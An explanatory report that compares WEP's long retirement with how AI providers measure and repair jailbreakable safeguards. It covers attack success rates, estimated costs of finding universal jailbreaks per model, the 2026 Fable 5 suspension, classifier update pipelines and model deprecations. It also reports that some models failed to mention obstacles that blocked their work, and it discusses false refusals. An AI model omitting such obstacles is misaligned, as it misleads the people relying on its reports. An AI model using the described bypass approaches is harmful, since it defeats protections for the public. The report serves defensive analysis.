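For years, according to Jisc, certification rules required access points to come with encryption switched off, so buyers had to turn it on. By September 2010 the Wi-Fi Alliance had changed the rule to allow, but not require, manufacturers to ship products with WPA2 already on.

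The best evidence that defaults helped is indirect and comes from the London homes mentioned earlier, whose internet providers supplied routers with WPA2 switched on. But these households got new equipment along with the new setting, so the setting alone may not explain their better protection. A secure default on new routers also doesn't help a home with an old router until someone replaces it.

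### The IEEE keeps the text

The IEEE left WEP in the Wi-Fi standard in 2018 out of the same concern for old equipment. *Watch Out! It's Now Obsolete* (Carpenter, 2020) quotes an official record in which keeping the WEP text received the most support. Nobody had favoured this in the straw poll described earlier, so the members may have voted on different options each time.

The group did change WEP's label from "deprecated", which it had carried since 2004, to "obsolete". Carpenter checked what had happened to other features labeled obsolete. All those marked in the 2012 edition had been removed by 2016, and 25 of the 29 marked in 2016 were absent from the draft of the next edition. The new label was therefore a fairly reliable sign that WEP would eventually be removed from the standard, but removing a feature from the standard doesn't change devices that already use it.

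### Mandate or ordinary replacement?

Of the industry-wide rules in the table, only the payment card deadline of June 2010 required owners to stop using WEP equipment they already had. It also carried a penalty that a shop could not easily ignore. It is therefore the most likely of these rules to have made owners upgrade, but there is little direct evidence of how many did so because of it.

Retailers were also replacing old equipment for other reasons. If they had replaced a fifth of their remaining WEP access points each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, and the total number of access points had stayed the same, WEP's share would have fallen from 25% in late 2008 to about 17% by the deadline without any rule. Only a much larger fall would suggest that the mandate had an effect. The two AirDefense surveys were too early to show whether this happened, since the second was already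 under way when the card industry released the new rule.

Later figures don't isolate the rule's effect either. Two years after the deadline, the security company Trustwave (2012) ranked WEP sixth among the network problems it listed, but its list was not limited to businesses that took cards. The 15% of business networks reported to be using WEP in 2013 also included companies the rule did not cover. A fair test would compare card merchants with similar businesses outside the rule, before and after June 2010.

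Owners of home networks faced no deadline. They stopped using WEP as they bought new routers or received them from internet providers. Certification and factory settings determined what those routers could do and could make each replacement safer, but owners still decided when to replace their routers.

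## When does an AI safeguard count as broken?

The payment-card industry could ban WEP by name because hardly anyone still disputed that it had failed. Recovering a network's key ended all the protection WEP gave it, and anyone could check a recovered key by trying to decrypt the next packet with it.

AI safeguards have no agreed test for when they count as broken, and in June 2026 this led to a public disagreement. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until 1 July. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, apparently the one that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known.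 *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) called the technique a "disputed jailbreak". The dispute was about how much it mattered that someone had got past a safeguard, which nobody denied. The answer depends on the topic, the effort involved and what the attacker gained.

### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer on a fixed set of requests. Because the set is fixed, testers can compare models. *FORTRESS* (2025), for example, is a test set for misuse relevant to national security and public safety, which broader tests often neglect.

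An average over a test set can hide weak spots. A model that fails on 1% of requests across ten equal categories may fail on 1% in each, or on 10% in one and none in the rest. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. A panel of three AI models checked each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but in the researchers' view, overall figures understated the remaining weakness.

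Someone planning serious harm usually needs many answers, so testers also look for universal jailbreaks, though their definitions differ. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a method that is automatic or trivial to carry out and gets the same response to a question as unrestricted access would. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, uses a looser threshold, requiring success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that works on 80% of requests would meet FAR.AI's definition but not the stricter one.

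Testers also record how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, in hours of expert work or in dollars. This is more informative than recording only whether they found one, if a patient expert nearly always finds one eventually.

None of these measures shows whether the answers are useful. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Even a high grade is relative to the model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, cautions that a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't follow.

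The value of an answer also depends on what else is available. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real and severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

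A safeguard can score well on all of these measures just by blocking more requests, so testers also need to count false refusals. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it deliberately blocks. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a request, it goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a false refusal may mean a weaker answer instead of none.

Developers have no agreed way to report on their safeguards, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. It recommends that they publish results on shared tests, including false refusals, and report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does when they succeed. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since the same model may have different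 safeguards on different platforms.

### A hundred attempts against a 99% classifier

Suppose that a classifier blocks 99% of single attempts, an invented figure, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

*P* = 1 − 0.99^*n*

For 100 attempts this is about 63%. The table also shows a classifier that blocks 99.9%.

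| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through, 99% blocked | Chance that at least one gets through, 99.9% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If one classifier fails a tenth as often as another, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of getting past it. If attempts are free and unlimited, the attacker will soon get past either one.

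A provider can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts. If it closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of getting anything through on that account is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. To reach 63%, an attacker would need up to 20 accounts. Opening that many is a minor nuisance if each takes a minute, but a serious obstacle if each requires a new verified identity. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. One group of testers looks for jailbreaks without losing their accounts, a second group works out how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first group's results.

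Dropping the assumption of independence can also change the figure in either direction. If nine in ten techniques never work against the classifier and the tenth works on 10% of attempts, the average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks one technique at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because the technique is probably one that never works. Picking a new technique at random for each attempt brings the chance back up to 63%.

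Attackers can also learn from being blocked. If their success rate rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 3% on the hundredth, the chance that at least one of the hundred attempts succeeds is about 87%.

One answer may not be enough to do harm. Someone who needs 20 answers and has a 1% chance of getting one on each attempt will need 2,000 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, they might need little more than 20. For the same reason, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) treats a universal jailbreak as a different kind of failure from getting a model to say something toxic once.

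### What outside testers have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has the most detailed public figures on how much effort experts need to break safeguards. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

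The effort needed to break safeguards varied greatly. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. An expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

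This is good evidence that safeguards can become much harder to defeat, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. AISI doesn't name the two systems, and it found large differences between recent systems from different companies, so some of the gap may reflect who made each system rather than when it was made. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, which is plausible, but this comparison didn't measure it.

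According to Davies, AISI's testers needed five hours for a jailbreak on biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than hosted ones.

More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

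The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that safeguards are improving but people can still get around them, especially on open-weight models, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. An update to the previous edition had described safeguards as "fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks", according to the *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

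AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and AISI had listed no second edition among its publications by late October 2026. In more recent tests, from July 2026, FAR.AI researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

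| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 (cyberattacks alone: $24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

Some models cost at least 240 times as much to attack as the cheapest. FAR.AI warns that these figures assume a low-effort attacker. With an expert, the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models rose about tenfold. The researchers also held some attacks back. Finding nothing on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shows that those models resist recombinations of familiar attacks, not that they would resist a specialist who invents a new one.

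Anthropic's own reports on Fable 5 support the same conclusion. It says that testers including AISI, the US government and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity by 12 June. That is far more than the seven hours in AISI's earlier comparison, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the thousands of hours are a total across many people and cover cybersecurity rather than biology.

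In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest level on its draft severity scale, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the model a wide safety margin because it was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, yet reports fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. If both results hold up in ordinary use, they are a real improvement, because the easiest way to stop more attacks is to refuse more often.

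### Are they all broken?

One view is that all safeguards are broken if experts can defeat every one they test. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about refusal training. Developers patch each jailbreak as it appears, and attackers move on to a similar one. A new prompt takes little effort to write, while a new defence takes substantial work and often fails against other attacks. The researchers note that one simple phrase could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's models for 22 months. They expect attackers to keep winning until developers design models for security from the start.

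WEP's history supports their suspicion of patches. But most of their evidence is from 2024 or earlier and concerns refusal training. Companies had not yet added the classifiers that AISI credits with some of the later progress. Their argument that defenders cannot keep up also depends on attacks needing far fewer resources than defences, so defenders might keep up if attacks needed many more resources.

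AISI takes a more favourable view of safeguards that slow attackers down. It doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so someone will eventually offer that ability without protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay this and give others time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, has also become less pessimistic. Until recently he was fairly doubtful that defences could work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

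How much protection a delay gives depends on how long the attacker's whole project takes. Clymer and colleagues make this explicit. Let *r* be the number of answers an attacker has obtained, *Q* the number they could get per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time they spend getting around the safeguards. If *p* is the chance of success after a given time, then

*p*_with safeguards(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without safeguards(*r*/*Q*)

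The attacker has the same chance of success as before but has to work longer for it. Safeguards reduce the risk to the extent that attackers give up before they succeed.

Suppose a hypothetical project needs 100 answers and gets through two a day, so it takes 50 days. If getting around the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the project takes 100 days, and many people might abandon it. But if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it keeps working, the project takes about 51 days. Someone prepared to work for 50 days is unlikely to give up over one more. If the provider notices and blocks each jailbreak after ten days' use, the attacker needs five of them, and the project takes only about 55 days.

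The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours protects against people who would try for only an afternoon, and probably against many novices. By itself, it does little to stop a skilled and determined attacker. Attackers could also need almost no time or money if someone else published a working jailbreak. The estimated cost of $14,000 for the best models is a bigger obstacle, but Clymer and colleagues' example attacker is a novice with up to $30,000, who might be able to afford it.

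Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If they could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58, the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would hardly matter for that request. Stronger safeguards matter most for tasks that only the best-protected models can do.

The claim that all safeguards are broken is too sweeping, especially as testers had not found universal jailbreaks for some of the 2026 models. Making attacks harder does provide real protection, but only if they are difficult for the attackers who matter and stay that way. Attacks on WEP became easier over time.

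### Evidence for retiring a safeguard

A single jailbreak is rarely a good reason to replace a safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The time testers need to find a new jailbreak after each of several patches is more informative. If they need 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak at first, then 15, 40 and 90 hours after successive patches, the patches are working. If they need 7, 8, 6 and 7 hours, the patches are only removing individual attacks from a large supply, and the developer should look for a different design.

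This comparison is fair only if the testers are free to invent new attacks. Clymer and colleagues would bar developers from training a safeguard on the testers' prompts, except through ordinary patching, because the safeguard might learn to recognise those testers' habits. They also want testing to continue after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses.

A shared cause is even stronger evidence that a safeguard is broken. If many different jailbreaks succeed because a classifier never receives some part of the exchange, more training examples won't fix the problem. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

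Rising false refusals can also show that a safeguard's design has reached its limit. If each patch blocks the latest attack only by refusing more harmless requests, the developer is making the safeguard stricter without making it better at telling attacks from harmless requests. Comparing how many attacks the old and new designs block at the same rate of false refusals would show whether the replacement is better.

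Whether a safeguard counts as broken also depends on how much time there is to repair it. Clymer and colleagues propose that once tests predict that the risk will exceed an agreed limit, a developer should correct the model within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In their simulation, which used example figures for a kind of harm that takes weeks or months to prepare, the risk took three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. Where an attacker could cause serious harm within days, a safeguard that takes a month to repair has failed for practical purposes, and the developer would have to restrict access while building a replacement.

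## How fast can a provider replace a safeguard on a model it hosts?

WEP lasted so long mainly because millions of owners each had to act. A company that hosts its own model avoids this delay, because every user gets a new classifier as soon as the company switches it on.

The work before that point still takes time. Someone reports the failure, or monitoring software detects it, and staff confirm that it is real. They produce new training data, retrain the safeguard, and check that it doesn't refuse more harmless requests or miss attacks it used to catch. They try it on part of the traffic before releasing it to everyone. Published times for these steps range from two hours to a month, and some steps have no published time.

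### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each family of them after seeing only a few examples, rather than building a safeguard that resists every attack from the start. Outsiders had already broken some of the best new defences within hours of their release.

They tested this on six families of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts. In the best of their five methods, they took one successful jailbreak from each family, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, and retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless conversations.

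Attacks from the same families then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions that the classifier had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of attacks had worked before, less than 0.25% of those from the same families and less than 4% of the altered versions would still work.

When the researchers trained the classifier on all the imitations, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12% when they trained it only on the single examples, repeated many times. False refusals rose only slightly, but this result is somewhat optimistic because the harmless conversations used for training and testing came from the same collection.

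The experiment measured how many examples a defence needs but did not measure how long an update takes. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They acknowledged that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm, since the provider learns of a new attack only after it has worked.

### Rewriting the rules

A provider can also produce training data without waiting for attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. Language models then write example conversations for each category, and other software translates, rephrases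 and disguises them. To cover a new danger, staff change the list and regenerate the data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten dangerous questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

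One report did seem to succeed. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) afterwards, so retraining the classifier would not have helped. Cunningham and colleagues later found that such infrastructure bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak, and concluded that developers must test the whole system. Bittau and colleagues had drawn much the same lesson from their 2006 attack on WEP.

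The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a more practical version from a smaller model. The new version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and the version with the acceptable refusal rate had only automated tests.

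### A new design a year later

Further testing showed that checking prompts and answers separately was a weakness. In January 2026, a year after publishing the original safeguard, Anthropic published its replacement, the exchange classifier described earlier.

Testers had found four universal jailbreaks for the old design, after an average of 27 hours each, but only one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Anthropic then worked to reduce the computing the new design needed. The final version, which used a linear probe to screen all traffic, added 3.5% as much computing as the old pair of classifiers had.

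Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final version. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of finding no more than one would be

*P* = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

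So the final version is probably harder to defeat than the old one, but the difference could be due to luck. The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version just before the final one, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Most of the fall in false refusals came before the change of design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but when they built the old design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

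The 0.05% comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which the classifiers could not block anything. This test, called a shadow deployment, ran for a month from 1 December 2025.

### Sixteen hours for one threat

The most detailed published timings come from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for screening conversations with customers' AI systems. Its staff used to update the classifier by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat and limited them to three or four threats a month. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the largely automatic process that took over in April 2026:

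1. Staff confirm the failure and prepare at least 30 examples of it, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training conversations in about five hours. Half are harmful, and many of the harmless ones closely resemble them.
3. Software checks the conversations and selects the most useful in about three hours. It keeps all those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the others.
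4. Eight high-end AI chips retrain the classifier in about six hours.

The total is about 16 hours. Two of the six updates that the researchers studied needed another eight hours of corrective training.

The harmless look-alikes teach the classifier to judge what a user wants, not only the topic or style of the request. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but only because it blocked most role-play, including 67% of the harmless requests. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. For gambling, the update raised detection of harmful requests from 43% to 99% and cut the share of harmless requests blocked from 18% to 1.5%.

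Before release, the software calculates an F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

*F*₁ = 2*H* / (2*H* + *M* + *R*)

Here *H* is the number of harmful requests caught, *M* the number missed and *R* the number of false refusals. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful requests and blocks 5 of 100 harmless ones, its score is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%. An update can go ahead if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90%, the process returns to generating new data.

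This rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up to 30 points over six updates. In practice, the score for the first threat fell only from 96.65% after its own update to 96.24% five updates later.

From April to June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text, and the models that write the training data handle that language poorly. Staff took over after two failed attempts.

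The 16 hours don't include the time before anyone notices a threat or Sangfor's review before release. Ming and colleagues don't say how long the review takes. Sangfor's staff find new jailbreaks through customer feedback, their own attacks, research papers and online forums. Software also looks for clusters of conversations unlike anything in the training data, but a person must confirm each finding. Ming and colleagues kept this step because an attacker could otherwise plant misleading examples in the training data.

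Fully automatic detection can also miss harmful requests that look like ordinary conversation. When the researchers compared their process with AdaptiveGuard, a system that updates itself when prompts look unusual, AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two kinds of misinformation for this reason.

### Updating without retraining

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that can be updated without retraining. The system compares each new prompt, and then the model's answer, with a store of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack methods, and answers that jailbreaks have produced. The provider updates the safeguard by adding entries to the store.

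Starting with an empty store, the system detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 of them. With a full store, it detected 93.9% of attacks on one of the models it protected and refused 1.6% of harmless prompts. The researchers chose older, weakly protected models for these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how much the system would add to a modern model's own safeguards.

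A large provider would probably find these checks too slow and expensive. A harmless prompt goes through both, which takes 10.4 seconds and costs about 0.9 cents in total. At 100 million prompts a day, the checks would cost about $900,000 a day, and they would produce 1.6 million false refusals a day if the false refusal rate from testing held.

The system also learns only from attacks that the answer check catches. In a test with jailbreaks known to work, 13.7% got past the prompt check, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, the system would therefore learn from about 22 and miss about 115, which someone else would have to report.

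### Fixes on models in use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad safeguards. According to Anthropic, these sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to help find new jailbreaks. An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first and that improvements would follow.

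The first urgent repair was the new classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. By 30 June, 18 days after the US export-control order, Anthropic had trained it and government testers had examined it. Those 18 days included negotiations with the government, so the training may have taken much less time. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access later than others.

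Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have acted sooner. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the government issued the order when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model." Anthropic says only that the order followed the government's discovery of the report. Either way, as the model's host, Anthropic could switch the model off until the repair was ready, an option that WEP's manufacturers lacked.

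The biology safeguards took longer to improve. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts, producing new data, retraining the classifier and checking the result. Anthropic released the update on 7 August, 59 days after launch, and it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

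Some fixes need no retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. But the instructions don't change the model, so the problem could return wherever someone uses it without them.

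Other weaknesses have apparently stayed open for months. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, reports a security researcher's claim that Anthropic did not answer e-mails about ways around its chatbots' protections. The researcher and collaborators at CERT, the security-response centre, had described these methods in July. According to the headline, one still worked on 5 December, at least four months later. This is one side's account, and Anthropic may have judged the problem minor. But a simple weakness can last even when the provider controls every copy, as did the phrase that overrode instructions on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

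Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack a power grid, it promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its draft severity scale sets no deadline for fixing less severe jailbreaks.

### Which steps take hours and which take weeks?

| Step | Published time | Source |
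|---|---|---|
| Report or detection | No typical time published | – |
| Confirmation | About 2 hours | Ming and colleagues |
| New training data, including checks | About 8 hours | Ming and colleagues |
| Retraining | About 6 hours, or 14 with corrective training | Ming and colleagues |
| Check for false refusals and lost coverage | No separate time published | – |
| All the steps from new rules to final checks, for biology | "Several weeks" | Anthropic |
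| Limited release | One month, as a shadow deployment | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Review and full release | No time published | – |

The difference between 16 hours and several weeks probably comes from how long people need to decide what to block, and has little to do with computing. Language models can write thousands of training conversations overnight. Sangfor's classifier is small, and its staff could describe each threat with a few dozen examples. Anthropic had to decide which biology questions were safe to answer, and the same question can come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon.

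Clymer and colleagues' proposed limit of one month for correcting a model looks achievable on these figures. Sangfor's process would take less than a day, and fixing the Amazon jailbreak took 18 days at most. A provider that ran a month-long shadow deployment before every repair would miss the limit, so it would need a shorter trial for urgent repairs. The month also has to start when someone reports the problem, because otherwise a report that nobody answers would never count as late.

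### The cost of haste

A provider in a hurry can block a new attack by making its classifier stricter, and harmless users pay for this. With *N* harmless conversations a day and a false-refusal rate that rises from *f*₁ to *f*₂, the number of extra refusals per day is

*N* × (*f*₂ − *f*₁)

If a provider handles 100 million harmless conversations a day and a hasty update raises false refusals from 0.1% to 0.3%, the update blocks 200,000 more of them each day. If the provider takes 59 days to refine the update, as long as Anthropic took to refine its biology safeguards, the update blocks an extra 11.8 million harmless conversations in total.

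Waiting also allows harm. If the new jailbreak produces 500 harmful conversations a day (another invented figure), spending two weeks on a more precise classifier would let 7,000 of them through. Releasing the crude version immediately would block 2.8 million harmless conversations in the same two weeks, or 400 for each harmful one. That would be worth it if the jailbreak gave real help with a biological weapon, but not if it only found software flaws that other tools can find. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes an early release less disruptive, since most of those users still get a useful answer.

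A provider can measure a rise of this size quickly if it has enough traffic. In 1,000 test conversations, it would expect one false refusal before the update and three after, which could easily be chance. A shadow deployment on 1% of traffic would cover a million conversations in a day, with about 1,000 false refusals before the update and 3,000 after.

The overall rate can still hide a much higher rate for a rare subject. If biology makes up 0.2% of the harmless conversations, blocking every harmless biology conversation would raise the overall rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. The provider therefore needs separate figures for each subject, and rare subjects take longer to measure, which is one good reason for a trial to last weeks.

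### Do the fixes work on new attacks?

Sangfor's updates are an unusually clear test because the researchers scored every version of the classifier on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on.

| Threat | F1 score, original version | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
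| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Updates for other threats raised the classifier's score on a given threat by only 3 to 11 points. The update for that threat then added another 11 to 74 points. After five rounds of repairs, the classifier was therefore still poorly prepared for requests written in mathematical symbols.

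The updates did carry over to other versions of the same attack. For the three kinds of disguise in the table, Ming and colleagues also tested attacks built with other groups' published methods, which they had not used for training. The final classifier scored between 92% and 97% on these. Peng and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that protection was strong against familiar attacks and somewhat weaker against altered ones.

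Both studies used test attacks that were fixed in advance, but real attackers can study an updated safeguard and adapt. Chang and colleagues tested a simple form of adaptation by replacing words with synonyms until prompts no longer resembled the stored ones. More prompts got past the comparison with stored prompts, but the check against known attack methods still caught most of them. Their system was weaker against attacks that use a second language model to keep rewriting a prompt, detecting between 70% and 91% of them.

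Nearly all the fast updates are patches. Sangfor retrains its classifier from scratch each time, so its weights may all change, but it still examines the same information in the same way. The classifier that blocked Amazon's technique and the instructions in Codex were also patches. These patches are better than the filters for WEP's weak IVs, which stopped only the IVs on a list, because a retrained classifier also detects many variants that weren't in its training data.

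Sangfor's classifier examines one request or one exchange at a time, so it could miss an attack spread over a long conversation, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Catching that attack would require replacing the classifier with a new design, which a provider has to invent and test before switching it on. Anthropic's exchange classifier appeared a year after the one it replaced.

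## Which deployed models cannot be upgraded by their developer?

A provider can make repairs like these because it controls the servers its models run on. Other deployed models run on a cloud company's servers, on phones and laptops, or on the machines of people who downloaded the weights. Even on a provider's own servers, some customers keep using an old version.

| Deployment | What the model's developer can change | What depends on someone else |
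|---|---|---|
| Hosted, newest version | Everything | Nothing |
| Hosted, old version | Classifiers and accounts at any time; the weights only by retiring the version | How soon customers move, up to the shutdown date |
| Hosted by a cloud company | The versions it supplies | When the cloud company installs a fix or retires an old version |
| Product with another company's classifier | The model behind the product | Whether the product's maker updates the classifier |
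| Built into a phone or a laptop program | New weights, sent as a software update | Whether the device still gets updates and its owner installs them |
| Downloaded open weights, including altered copies | Nothing in existing copies | Everything |

The developer has lost control only of downloaded weights. It can still upgrade the model in the other cases, but some users may wait months to receive the upgrade.

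### Old versions on a provider's servers

Companies that build on a hosted model often pin their software to a dated version, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, so that the model's behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. The weights of a pinned version stay the same, and so does its refusal training. The provider can still put a newer classifier in front of it, but the customer is exposed to any flaw in the weights until they move to another version or the provider retires the old one.

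Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It can also retire models sooner if safety requires it.

| Version | Notice | Shutdown | Days of notice | Age at shutdown |
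|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 29 months |

Each version's age is measured from the date in its name. GPT-4o got three months' notice, although the policy seems to require six, and OpenAI gives no reason.

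Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A model with weak refusal training therefore leaves the company's servers on a schedule, even if nobody has decided that the training failed. WEP access points had no retirement schedule, and most owners could keep using an old one until it broke.

The schedules have gaps. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, and Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 but has not set a retirement date. In each case, the provider can still end access. Even variants that customers have trained on OpenAI's platform shut down on the same day as the model they came from.

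### Copies that other companies run

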